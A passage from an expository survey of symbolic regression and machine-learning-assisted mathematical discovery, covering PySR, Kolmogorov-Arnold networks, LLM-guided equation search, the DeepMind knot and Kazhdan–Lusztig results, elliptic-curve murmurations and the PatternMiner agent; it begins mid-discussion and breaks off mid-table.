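The quadratic result shows that a search can find the feature without a person supplying it. The other three trials must have averaged about 95.5%, and formulas with the right shape but the wrong constant can score that high. With evenly spread coefficients, for example, b² − 3ac is right 97.4% of the time and b² − 5ac is right 98.2% of the time. So the average score doesn't show how close those three trials came to the discriminant.

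Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub call the drop after cubics a "Complexity Cliff", but PySR did slightly better on quintics than on quartics. They also label the scores only as accuracy, while comparing them with the networks' balanced accuracy. A score of 53.5% would be well above the 33% expected from guessing if it is balanced accuracy, but if it is ordinary accuracy, it could be worse than always answering "one real root", which would be right for 66% of the random quintics in Zhao's thesis.

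They used a fixed search depth, set of operators and computing budget, and accept that a deeper search might do better. The paper doesn't list the operators, which matter because no formula made only from +, − and × can give the root count they were searching for exactly. Such a formula would be a polynomial in the coefficients, and a polynomial that equals 1 throughout a region equals 1 everywhere, so it can't match a count that varies.

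Quadratics and cubics have only two classes, so applying a threshold to the discriminant solves this problem. Quartics and quintics have three classes, and their exact rules combine the signs of several expressions. For quintics, Gonzalez and Weinberg's four expressions have 95 terms in total. PySR may therefore have scored low on these polynomials because no short formula was available, as well as because the search was too brief.

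### Splitting a formula into parts

A long formula is easier to find in pieces. Suppose a 13-node formula consists of a seven-node formula whose result is an input to another seven-node formula. A search for the whole formula covers 1.6 billion candidates. If the intermediate result is known, a separate search for each seven-node formula covers only 34,560.

In 2020, Miles Cranmer and co-authors used a neural network to provide the intermediate results. One of their test problems was to find the force law between simulated particles.

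1. They trained a network made of two small parts. The first takes the properties of two particles and produces a few numbers, called a message. The program adds up all the messages for a particle, and the second part turns the total into the particle's acceleration.
2. They encouraged the network to use as few numbers as possible in each message.
3. They recorded the inputs and outputs of each part and ran symbolic regression on them separately.
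4. They combined the resulting formulas into one.

The messages were close to weighted sums of the components of the true forces, and the searches recovered known force laws. The method also produced a new formula for the concentration of dark matter from data in a simulation of the universe. Cranmer later described the approach as a way to interpret a network and apply symbolic regression to data with many columns.

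People had put a lot of physics into the network's design by assuming that particles interact in pairs, that every pair follows the same law, and that the effects on a particle add up. That left a fairly short function of properties such as distance and mass.

A similar network for quadratics could compress a, b and c into one number before predicting the class. Its designer would have to guess that one number is enough. Training would determine only the sign of that number, so the formula for that number could be longer than b² − 4ac.

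Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, divide a formula into even smaller parts. The network learns a separate curve for each connection, and its units only add the results. After training, the user removes connections that contribute little and replaces each remaining curve with a familiar function, such as x² or sin x, that has nearly the same shape.

The discriminant fits this design exactly, because 4ac = (a + c)² − (a − c)². It follows that

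b² − 4ac = b² − (a + c)² + (a − c)²

The first layer can compute b, a + c and a − c as weighted sums of the inputs, and the second can square them. Anyone who recognised the three parabolas could multiply out the brackets and get the discriminant. But a network trained only on "real" and "not real" labels might find a different set of curves.

People still have to choose the number of layers and units, how many connections to remove, which familiar functions to try and how close a match must be. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks are named after a theorem that any continuous function on a bounded region can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The theorem doesn't guarantee readable formulas, because the one-variable functions may be too irregular to match any familiar one.

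### Searches guided by language models

Most of PySR's mutations are random. A language model can propose changes using knowledge of the subject. *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, LLM-SR. The prompt gives the problem, the physical meaning of each variable, and some of the best formulas so far. The model writes a new formula as a Python function with adjustable constants, and ordinary software then fits the constants and measures the error.

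One difficulty in testing these systems is that the model may have seen the answer in training. LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 240 problems designed to reduce this risk. Of these, 111 are physics equations rewritten through substitutions and algebra so that they no longer look like the textbook versions. The other 129, from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, combine standard scientific terms with invented ones.

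Liu and colleagues also studied what information about the data a model needs. They took one benchmark equation, where the answer is the product of two variables divided by the product of two others, and removed the variables' names and the physical background. With no data, or with 12 data points, the search made little progress in 100 steps. They then added summary statistics, including how well the logarithm of the answer correlated with the logarithm of each input. The model inferred that the answer was a product of powers, and the error fell to around 10⁻¹³. By choosing to include logarithms, the researchers had given the model a strong clue about the equation's form.

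Their own system, ProAug, has the model write code to analyse the data before it proposes a formula. On 17 of the rewritten physics equations, this reduced the average error from 0.230 to 0.067, where 1 is the error from always predicting the mean. They didn't report how often the system found the correct equation.

A formula can fit the data without having the correct form. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *L2G-SR* that x − x³/6 is close to sin x when x is small, although its structure is completely different. They trained a separate network to estimate how far a formula's structure is from that of the unknown target, and used both this estimate and the numerical error to guide the search.

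On the 44 physics problems in LLM-SRBench, their system fitted 89% to within 1%, after they discarded the 5% of data points with the largest relative errors in each problem. Without the structural estimate, it fitted 74%. The final formulas still had an average edit distance of 0.24 from the correct ones, roughly one edit for every four nodes. Even a distance of zero doesn't guarantee the correct formula, since this measure treats x² and x³ as identical.

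In one case, the search built on a formula with an error of 1.02 instead of one with an error of 0.05, because the first one's structure appeared closer to the target. The next version fitted almost perfectly. The quadratic search involves a similar choice between b × b − a × c, which has nearly the right structure, and 6.25 − a × c, which is more accurate.

Language-model systems have also beaten PySR on numerical fit. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, found that such systems had lower errors than PySR on equations for nonlinear systems that change over time, especially on data outside the training range. Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, compared PySR with IGSR, in which a language model suggests terms and the program keeps the six that most improve the fit. On six biological and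 medical datasets, IGSR had an average rank of 1.17 among methods that produce readable formulas, and PySR had 6.17. PySR didn't finish within three hours on the dataset with 263 columns.

The comparison is uneven because the language model receives a description of the variables and PySR doesn't. A person wrote that description, and it can suggest which terms to try.

On one of these datasets, a simulation of lung cancer treatment, Saveliev and colleagues knew the true equations, which have seven terms. In 12 of 25 runs, IGSR found the same six correct terms. In the other 13, it replaced part of the tumour-growth formula with approximations such as a square root or a logarithm. No run found the seventh term, which has little effect on the data. IGSR was limited to six terms, so it could not have recovered the whole equation in any case.

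*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test, in which 14 language models worked on 118 problems from current research in six scientific fields. Each model could run Python code and had up to 30 turns. The problems came in two versions.

- In the real version, the model received scientific data and had to propose a formula that predicted unseen data. A score of 50% matched the best published formula. GPT-6 did best, with an average of 51.3%.
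- In the altered version, the researchers changed the structure of a published law, for example by adding a term, and built a simulator that followed the new law. The model chose which measurements to make and tried to work out the law. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of problems, and GPT-4o-mini in none. The average across models was about 12–13%.

The altered laws show how much models rely on memory. For the 11 published formulas that every model could recall without seeing any data, the models recovered the published part of the altered law 92% of the time, compared with 61% for the 46 formulas that no model could recall. They recovered the complete law about equally rarely in both groups. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the familiar part, but none found the whole law.

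A good fit to the real data also poorly predicted success with the altered law. Across problems, GPT-6's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.06. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Huang, Liu and colleagues didn't test PySR, so their results don't show whether a conventional search would have recovered more of the altered laws.

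### What a person still fixes

All these searches depend on which variables a person provides. With α and β as columns, the cubic rule 4α³ − β² takes 11 nodes, and there are 7.4 million possible formulas of that length, compared with 10²² for the version in A, B and C. Someone who knows to shift the cubic so that its squared term disappears, which gives α and β, has therefore made the search far smaller before it begins.

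The list of operators can contain just as much knowledge. PySR lets users define their own operators and decide how much each one adds to a formula's length. Cranmer argues that the simplest formula is the one its user finds easiest to interpret, which differs between fields. But if a user defined an operator that counted sign changes at a polynomial's critical points, the search for Crit8 would take a single step, because the user would have supplied the feature as an operator instead of a column.

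People also choose the loss, the measure of error that the search is designed to reduce. For quadratics, they have to decide whether the formula should produce the number of real roots or only a value whose sign shows whether there are two, one or none. The discriminant always has the right sign, but it is a poor estimate of the number of roots, since it equals 4 for x² − 4x + 3 and 16 for x² − 4x, which both have two real roots.

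Finally, someone has to decide when to stop and which formula to keep. PySR leaves the choice from its final list to the user. Language-model agents can make the choice, but Huang, Liu and colleagues found that they often choose badly. The researchers had GPT-5.4-mini produce several formulas for each real problem and pick one. Increasing the number of formulas from five to 20 raised the best available scores for fit and scientific validity by about five percentage points each, but the scores of the formulas it picked rose by less than two. When it chose from five formulas, 60% of the time another formula was better on one of these measures and at least as good on the other.

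## Who supplied the features in mathematical discoveries made with machine learning?

In the best-documented discoveries, people supplied features at two stages. They chose the model's inputs, and after studying its predictions they defined a new quantity that made the pattern easy to state. The model showed that a relationship existed, and often which inputs it depended on.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, and several mathematicians described this method in *Nature* in 2021. According to Ju and Dong's *AI for Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians first guess that two kinds of quantity are related and train a network to predict one from the other. They then refine the guess using attribution, which ranks the inputs by their influence on the network, and repeat the cycle until they have a statement worth trying to prove.

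### The signature of a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that stay the same when the loop is bent without being cut. Some invariants come from algebra and others from geometry. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues looked for a connection between the two.

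The algebraic invariant was the signature, σ. Given a surface whose edge is the knot, a symmetric matrix records how loops on the surface wind around each other. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, the matrix has rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2.

The geometric invariants exist because the space around most knots has a natural hyperbolic geometry, in which it has a definite volume. The team used 17 columns of such measurements, including the volume, the length of a short closed path, the symmetries of the space, and the dimensions of the cusp (the region next to the knot). One of the datasets covered the roughly 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings.

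The network predicted the exact signature for about 78% of knots it had not seen. The team then measured how much the network's error changed, on average, when each input changed slightly. Three inputs had the largest effects, and a second network given only those three did about as well.

The three inputs were the longitudinal translation, λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, μ. They describe the surface of the cusp, a torus with a flat geometry, like a sheet of paper with its opposite edges joined. On the unrolled sheet, λ is an arrow representing one trip along the knot, and μ is an arrow representing one trip around the strand. If the sheet is turned so that λ points along the real axis, λ is a positive number and μ is a complex number.

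The mathematicians combined these three numbers into a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²)

Here K is the knot, Re means the real part, and μᵣ and μᵢ are the real and imaginary parts of μ. In an invented example with λ = 12 and μ = 0.6 + 1.2i, the slope is 12 × 0.6/(0.36 + 1.44) = 4. Geometrically, someone who leaves the meridian at right angles and walks straight across the surface until they meet it again has gone once along the longitude minus some multiple of the meridian, and that multiple is the slope.

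The data suggested that the slope is about twice the signature, so the invented knot should have a signature near 2. For the figure-eight knot, both are exactly 0. The first conjecture was that fixed constants c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume. Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians then constructed counterexamples. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021) explain why it fails in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*. If three strands of a knot run in the same direction and one adds full twists to them, each twist changes the slope by about 9 but twice the signature by only about 8. A hundred twists therefore open a gap of about 100, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The datasets presumably contained few knots like this. With two strands, both quantities change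 by about 4 per twist and no gap opens.

The theorem that they proved adds another geometric invariant:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K)/inj(K)³

The constant c is the same for all hyperbolic knots. The injectivity radius, inj(K), is roughly half the length of the shortest closed path in the space around the knot. Heavy twisting creates a very short closed path, so the right-hand side grows enough to allow the gap between the signature and half the slope. The theorem limits this gap but does not give a formula for the signature.

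Attribution identified the three columns but not how to combine them. Rule-extraction methods limited to thresholds or weighted sums cannot express λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), just as they cannot express the discriminant, but a search over formulas might have found it. The expression has 11 nodes, and about 176 million formulas of that size can be built from three columns, a constant and four operators. With all 17 columns there are about 1.5 trillion, so cutting the list to three made such a search about 8,000 times smaller.

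### Did it take a neural network?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the *Nature* paper within weeks of its publication in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). He argued that deep learning played a small part in the knot result and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. The experts did the decisive work by choosing the question and the invariants, combining three columns of data into the slope, and proving the theorem. Davis also objected to the phrase "guiding intuition". In his view, the network mainly helped rule out many possible conjectures and identify a few worth studying.

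Later work supports him on the size of the model. In 2024, Ziming Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of their Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 adjustable numbers, compared with about 300,000 in the original network.

Even so, the simplest statistics could have missed two of the three columns. A knot's mirror image has the opposite signature and the opposite μᵣ, but the same λ and μᵢ. In a dataset that contains every knot together with its mirror image, neither λ nor μᵢ alone is therefore correlated with the signature, just as x alone doesn't determine the sign of xy. An analyst would have had to examine the columns in combination, which ordinary statistical software can do.

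Simple models had already led to conjectures in this way. Ju and Dong describe an early study of geometries used in string theory, in which researchers rediscovered a known conjecture with linear regression, then formulated a new one using logistic regression and attribution. Mathematicians later proved the new conjecture.

Davies and colleagues claimed less for the network than some later writers have. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, write that DeepMind's team found connections that mathematicians had long failed to notice. In the *Nature* paper, the network is a tool for testing and directing the ideas of mathematicians, who propose the relationship, interpret the attribution, and formulate and prove the conjecture. Davis and Davies's team largely agree about who did what. They disagree about whether the network's share deserved the emphasis it got, and Davis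 has the better case for knots.

### Intervals between permutations

Davis accepted that deep learning played a much larger part in the *Nature* paper's other result, on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. These polynomials are important in representation theory, and each suitable pair of permutations has one.

An inversion is a pair of entries in the wrong order, so 2143 has two. An arrow goes from one permutation to another if exchanging two entries of the first gives the second, and the second has more inversions. The interval from u to v consists of every permutation on a route of arrows from u to v. Its length is the number of inversions in v minus the number in u. The following intervals all have length 3.

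| Interval | Permutations at each level | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 123 to 321 | 1, 2, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 1234 to 2341 | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 1324 to 3412 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1 + q |
| 2143 to 4231 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1 + q |

The last two intervals contain different permutations but have the same shape and the same polynomial. In the 1980s, George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that intervals with the same shape always have the same polynomial. This is called the combinatorial invariance conjecture. The standard calculation uses the names of the permutations in the interval, and nobody knew a general way to calculate the polynomial from the shape alone.

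Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from an interval represented as a graph. They tried several representations, and predictions became much more accurate with a graph based on earlier mathematical work.

They then used attribution to find which parts of each graph most influenced the prediction. Arrows that exchange the first or last item appeared in those parts more often than expected, although the network's input did not include which items each arrow exchanged. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting an interval into two parts, which they called a hypercube decomposition. One part is arranged like the corners and edges of a cube, possibly in many dimensions, and the other looks like an interval of permutations with one item fewer.

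In *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) used this idea to give a new formula for the polynomials. They proved that the formula works for one standard hypercube decomposition, which requires knowing the permutations, and conjectured that every other hypercube decomposition gives the same answer. One can recognise hypercube decompositions from the shape alone, so the conjecture would imply combinatorial invariance for permutations. The *Nature* team checked the conjecture on about three million intervals. Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved it for all intervals that start from the unshuffled order, the first substantial class to be proved.

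Mathematicians continued to make progress on the original conjecture case by case. In January 2026, *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of $q$ in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Barkley, Gaetz and Lam, 2026) proved that the shape determines the coefficient of q for all Coxeter groups, a large family of symmetry groups that includes the permutations. It also proved the full conjecture for all these groups for intervals of length at most 6. For permutations, *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) reports that mathematicians had settled the conjecture up to length 10 by May. *PatternMiner* (2026), which describes a language-model system's work on length 13, reports that they reached length 12 later in the year.

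In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and one of them claims to prove the whole combinatorial invariance conjecture. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection from the release, lists this manuscript as family 168, "Combinatorial invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials", and repeats OpenAI's warning that results without a computer-checked proof could have problems. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three and revised fourteen.

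*PatternMiner* treats the conjecture as resolved, but Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, who work on the same problem, write only that the manuscript "claims to prove" it (*Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues*, 2026). They also point out that a stronger version is still open. It concerns flipclasses, smaller pieces into which mathematicians divide the routes through an interval.

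Combinatorial invariance means that intervals with the same shape have the same polynomial, which could be true even if nobody knew a short way to calculate the polynomial from the shape. The hypercube formula, by contrast, is an explicit procedure that uses a decomposition people defined.

### Sufficient conditions for e-positivity

*How to Use Deep Learning to Identify Sufficient Conditions* (Aliniaeifard and Li, 2025) adapted the *Nature* method to look for "if … then" statements about graphs. A graph here is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. Richard Stanley defined an algebraic expression for each graph that records every way to colour its vertices so that any two joined by an edge have different colours. A graph is e-positive if this expression has no negative coefficients when written in terms of the standard building blocks e₁, e₂, e₃ and their products.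 The examples below write e₂e₁ as e₂₁.

- Three vertices in a row give 3e₃ + e₂₁, so this graph is e-positive.
- One vertex joined to three others that are not joined to each other, a shape called a claw, gives 4e₄ + 5e₃₁ − 2e₂₂ + e₂₁₁, so it is not.

Nobody has a complete rule for which graphs are e-positive. Aliniaeifard and Li generated all connected graphs with nine vertices and calculated 44 invariants for each, such as the number of claws.

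1. They trained a network on all 44 invariants, which predicted e-positivity with 94.3% accuracy. Attribution by gradients gave them the 15 most influential columns.
2. They trained a second network on those 15, with a severe penalty for wrongly calling a graph e-positive. Its precision was 100% on the test set, but its accuracy was only 66.4%.
3. They plotted the four most influential columns of the second network against e-positivity and looked for ranges in which every graph had the same answer.

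The second network made no false positive predictions, but the e-positive graphs it missed made up 33.6% of the test set. That loss of coverage is acceptable for a sufficient condition, which only has to be right when it applies.

The plots suggested two rules about the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. If the independence number is 2, the graph is e-positive. If it is one more than half the number of vertices, rounded up (6 for a graph with nine vertices), the graph is not e-positive.

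Aliniaeifard and Li then searched the literature and found that the first rule was a known theorem. They also found that the second followed from an older result, that a connected e-positive graph can be divided into connected pieces of any chosen sizes. A connected e-positive graph with nine vertices can therefore be divided into four joined pairs and a single vertex. A set of vertices with no edges between them can include at most one from each piece, so it has at most five members. This division is therefore impossible for a graph with an independence number of 6. The claw fails in the same way, with four vertices and an independence number of 3.

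The rules were easy to state because one of the 44 columns contained the independence number. The networks narrowed these columns to four, and people found the rules by looking at plots. When Aliniaeifard and Li applied the original *Nature* procedure, without the penalty, it didn't lead to the known theorems.

They also based new conjectures on the observation that the six most influential columns in the first network were continuous quantities. One is transitivity, which measures how often two neighbours of a vertex are joined to each other. They conjecture that e-positive graphs tend to have higher transitivity. Such conjectures compare populations of graphs and usually can't settle whether a particular graph is e-positive.

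The attribution is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because a gradient depends on the units of its column. Transitivity runs from 0 to 1, while a graph with nine vertices can have 56 claws or more. A change of one unit therefore covers the whole range of transitivity but only a small part of the range of claw counts. Unless the columns are on a common scale, ranking them by gradient favours quantities with a small range, like transitivity.

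### Murmurations of elliptic curves

One of the most surprising patterns came from averaging. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + x + 1, and its rank is the number of independent infinite families of rational solutions it has. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational solutions. No known method is guaranteed to find the rank of every curve.

Douglas and Lee (2025), in *Mathematical Data Science*, recount how Lee, Yang-Hui He and two colleagues tried to predict the rank by machine learning. The two coefficients in an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b determine the curve, so they could have served as the raw input. The team instead used a description that number theorists already considered informative. For each prime p, they counted the solutions nₚ when one keeps only remainders after division by p, and calculated

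aₚ = p + 1 − nₚ

For p = 5, eight pairs (x, y) satisfy y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo p. Number theorists also count one extra point "at infinity", so nₚ = 9 and aₚ = 6 − 9 = −3.

The team calculated these numbers at 300 primes for 16,000 curves of rank 0 and 16,000 of rank 1. A weighted sum of them, fitted by logistic regression, was enough to predict the rank with nearly 99% accuracy. This is less surprising given the conjecture of Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer, which connects the rank to a function built from the aₚ. Taking logarithms turns a product in that conjecture into a sum. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used linear regression on computer-generated curves in the 1960s.

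The discovery came when the team looked for the reason behind the high accuracy.

1. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the data. It separated the curves by rank, although the method does not use the ranks.
2. They plotted the weights in that sum against the primes, and the weights rose and fell in waves.
3. To find out whether the waves came from the method or from the curves, they took all the curves of one rank with a similar conductor, a standard measure of a curve's complexity. They then averaged aₚ at each prime.

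The averages also oscillated, and those for rank 0 and rank 1 repeatedly changed places. Number theorists would have expected the rank 0 average to stay above the rank 1 average, because they knew that aₚ tends to be smaller for curves of higher rank. The same pattern appeared when the team repeated the calculation for conductors twice as large, and again for each further doubling. The team called the waves murmurations, after the shifting shapes of starling flocks.

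Andrew Sutherland found the same behaviour in related objects, and Nina Zubrilina proved that it occurs for modular forms, a class of functions closely connected to elliptic curves. Like the conjecture about transitivity, murmurations describe groups rather than individual objects, so they don't replace the classifier as a rule for finding the rank of one curve.

Anyone with the table of aₚ and ranks could have calculated these averages without training a model. People had chosen the aₚ, sorted the curves by rank and conductor, and decided to plot the result. Douglas and Lee conclude, much as Davis does, that the simplest methods are often the best and that how well a model fits mainly shows whether the data contain something worth understanding.

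Lee used the same approach on Kronecker coefficients, whole numbers that depend on three partitions of the same number n. A partition is a way to write n as a sum, such as 6 = 3 + 2 + 1. Classifiers predicted with up to 98% accuracy whether a coefficient is zero. Lee then made a table of how much each pair of partitions differs and used its main component to score each partition. He called this score the b-loading. For n = 6, the partition 6 scores 100 and 3 + 2 + 1 scores 0.

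Lee defined a threshold for each n as the lowest total b-loading among triples of partitions whose Kronecker coefficient is zero. The rule that any triple below the threshold has a nonzero coefficient is therefore true by definition, and finding the threshold for a new n requires knowing which triples have a coefficient of zero. For n = 20, the rule covers 31.8% of the 246 million possible triples. The interesting claim, that it continues to cover a substantial share of triples as n grows, is still a conjecture.

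### The Birch test

Yang-Hui He has promoted a test for AI discoveries, named after Bryan Birch of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. To pass, a discovery must be automatic (made by the machine without people steering it), interpretable (precise enough for mathematicians to state and study) and non-trivial (worth their effort). The table applies the test to the cases above.

| | Automatic | Interpretable | Non-trivial |
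|---|---|---|---|
| Knot signature | no, people chose the invariants and defined the slope | yes | yes, a new theorem |
| Hypercube decompositions | no, people chose the graph and found the structure | yes | yes, a new formula |
| e-positivity | no, people chose 44 invariants and read the plots | yes | partly, since the clearest rule was already known |
| Murmurations | no, people chose the data and took the averages | yes | yes, a new field of study |
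| b-loadings | no, people defined the score | partly, as the threshold depends on knowing the zeros | open |

They all fail the first criterion, as does the scaffolding map, a new algorithm for the zeta map that people worked out from a transformer's attention weights. Douglas and Lee wrote in 2025 that human mathematicians had so far carried out every step in this kind of research, including choices that nobody knew how to automate. Ju and Dong also consider deep mathematical insight indispensable for turning a model's output into theory.

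The work in OpenAI's manuscript was much closer to automatic. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, and used an average of about three hours of computing per solution. The proof of combinatorial invariance, if correct, is non-trivial, and mathematicians can read it. But the model started from a precise statement that Lusztig and Dyer had formulated about forty years earlier, whereas in the knot and elliptic-curve cases the discovery was finding the statement.

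## Can a language-model agent do the human's part?

In the knot and Kazhdan–Lusztig discoveries of 2021, mathematicians chose the input columns, and after training they worked out how to use the ones that mattered. A language model that has read much of the mathematical literature might be able to do both jobs. When asked for a useful quantity for quadratics, for example, it can name b² − 4ac. An agent, which is a language model that runs code and chooses its own next step, can also compute that quantity for thousands of examples, train a small model on it and test the resulting rule.

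Equation search guided by a language model is a narrower task than the agent's, because a person has already chosen the question and the data columns. The agent has to choose those too.

### How PatternMiner works

*PatternMiner* describes a system that a team based mainly at the University of Washington built for this purpose. The system consists of written instructions for an ordinary coding agent: five prompts, four record-keeping templates and three guides to methods. The user supplies a budget, some suggested reading and a broad objective, such as finding out when a certain family of numbers is zero. The agent then works through a cycle.

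1. **Surrogate task.** The agent turns the objective into a question that a small model can learn to answer, such as "is this number zero?", and decides how to write the mathematical objects as inputs.
2. **Data.** It computes labelled examples with mathematical software and keeps some back for testing.
3. **Small model.** It trains something light, anywhere from logistic regression to a small transformer, and compares it with a baseline such as always giving the most common answer.
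4. **Interpretation.** For trees and weighted sums, it reads off thresholds, importances and weights. For networks, it looks for inputs that produce similar activations, guesses a mathematical property they share, and fits a probe for that property. It repeats the probe on the raw data and on untrained networks as a check.
5. **Conjecture.** It states the pattern precisely and searches the literature, since the pattern may be a known theorem or follow from one.
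6. **Counterexample search.** It looks for examples that only just break the conjecture, and for examples that meet every known condition for a property but still lack it. These join the data for the next round.
7. **Proof attempt.** It can try to prove the conjecture at any point in the cycle. Every proof then goes through an adversarial review.

The developers applied the system to five problems from a list that Richard Stanley published in 2000. They report about 200 research sessions and new results on four of the problems.

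### From the largest parts to a known inequality

The remaining problem concerns Kronecker coefficients, which Lee studied for triples of partitions of a number n. The agent first tried to predict which coefficients are zero. It described each triple by n and the sizes of all the parts, and trained boosted trees and logistic regression on all 1,095 triples for n from 3 to 7. On the 6,984 triples for n = 8 and n = 9, boosted trees were right 89.1% of the time and logistic regression 77.5%.

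The trees put most of their importance on the columns that contained the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to Murnaghan's inequalities, which mathematicians already knew. If λ₁, μ₁ and ν₁ are the largest parts and the coefficient is not zero, then

n − λ₁ ≤ (n − μ₁) + (n − ν₁)

and the same is true when the three partitions change places. For example, take the partitions 2 + 2 + 2, 5 + 1 and 5 + 1 of the number 6. The left side is 6 − 2 = 4 and the right side is 1 + 1 = 2, so the coefficient must be zero. If 4 + 2 replaces 2 + 2 + 2, the left side falls to 2 and the inequality allows a nonzero coefficient, which is in fact 1.

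The trees did not contain this inequality. It is equivalent to μ₁ + ν₁ ≤ n + λ₁, which compares two sums of columns, whereas each test in the trees compares one column with a threshold. As in the knot case, the small model identified the columns but not how to combine them. The mathematicians who studied knots combined them by defining a new quantity, the slope, while the agent found the combination by matching the columns to a published theorem.

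The agent then studied zeros that Murnaghan's inequalities don't explain. The trees had correctly predicted 1,145 of these. From the first and second parts of their partitions, the agent conjectured a similar inequality with the two largest parts removed from each partition. The conjecture was false, because 1,344 of the 4,014 coefficients it predicted to be zero were positive. One counterexample is the triple 1 + 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 2 + 1. Removing the two largest parts from each leaves 1, 0 and 0. Since 1 is greater than 0 + 0, the conjecture predicts zero, but the coefficient is 1.

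Many of the unexplained zeros involved hooks, which are partitions like 4 + 1 + 1 in which every part after the first is 1. The agent changed the question from whether the coefficient is zero to whether it is at most 1 and whether it is at most 2. This led it to a theorem, published by Mercedes Rosas in 2001, that the coefficient is at most 2 if two of the partitions are hooks.

The agent's final observation may be new. It counted the different part sizes in each partition (three for 3 + 2 + 1, one for 2 + 2 + 2) and added the counts for the triple. Triples with higher totals tend to have larger coefficients. When two totals differed by at least four, ranking the coefficients by these totals was wrong in only 0.44% of comparisons for n = 10 and 11, and in 1.41% for n = 15. When the totals differed by one, the ranking was wrong in about 19% of comparisons for n = 10 and 11, and in about 25%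 for n = 15. The feature is simple and informative, but it doesn't determine any particular coefficient.

### Does it help to look inside the model?

The developers also tested whether an agent writes a better rule if it can see inside a trained network. They used Schubert structure constants, which are nonnegative integers that depend on three permutations. Each is the coefficient of one Schubert polynomial in the product of two others.

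A six-layer transformer had learned from about 18 million examples to choose which two neighbouring values to swap in the second permutation to make the resulting constant positive. Each test example was paired with another that has the same first and second permutations but a different third one, and no swap is valid for both. In one pair, the second permutation is 1 6 2 3 7 5 8 4 9 10 and the options are to swap 4 with 5 or 5 with 6. One example requires the first swap and the other requires the second. A rule that ignores the third permutation therefore gets at least one example in every pair wrong.

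Two sessions of GPT-6.1 Sol each had 60 minutes to write a rule for choosing a valid swap. They also had to pick the most influential of 19 sets of four attention heads. Both had the same tools, the same 320 pairs to study and the same transformer predictions. One session also saw, for each attention head, how the prediction changed when the head's output on one example in a pair replaced its output on the other.

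The developers tested both rules on 249 pairs that neither agent had seen.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and attention-head evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples with a valid swap | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
| Pairs with a valid swap for both examples | 174 of 249 | 214 of 249 |
| Success on pairs, with equal weight for each group of related pairs | 70.8% | 80.3% |
| Rank of the chosen set of heads, out of 19 | 2 | 1 |
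| Average effect of replacing that set's outputs | 10.46 | 16.18 |

Both rules succeeded on the same 168 pairs. The rule from the agent with the extra evidence succeeded on another 46, and the other rule on another six. The rule based on extra evidence is almost certainly better on pairs like these, although the gap in success rate shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 10 when each of the 22 groups of related pairs has equal weight.

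It is much less certain that the extra evidence caused the improvement, because each condition had only one agent, and two sessions with identical instructions could produce rules of different quality. Both rules used a known set of inequalities for Schubert polynomials. The better one added "descent cycling", another established technique, and a count of how many inequalities held with equality. Measurements of attention heads don't obviously suggest either addition, so the agent might have thought of them anyway. Running several sessions per condition would show how much the results vary by chance.

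The comparison of attention heads is even less informative. The agent without the extra evidence had no way to tell the 19 sets apart, so it picked the first on the list.

The better rule also did much worse than the transformer, choosing valid swaps for both examples in 214 of the 249 pairs, compared with the transformer's 248. So even though the agent could see the transformer's attention heads, it could not write down everything the transformer had learned.

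A separate comparison tested whether training a small model helps an agent at all. Schubert constants count the solutions of a geometric problem about nested spaces of increasing dimension. A projection test keeps only some of those dimensions, and if the reduced problem has no solution, the constant must be zero. Two agents searched for zero constants that no projection test could detect without keeping many dimensions. Only one agent had instructions to train a small model.

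| Dimensions that the test must keep | Queries without a small model | Queries with a small model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 438 | 78 |
| 5 | 7,112 | 784 |
| 6 | 18,591 | 2,953 |

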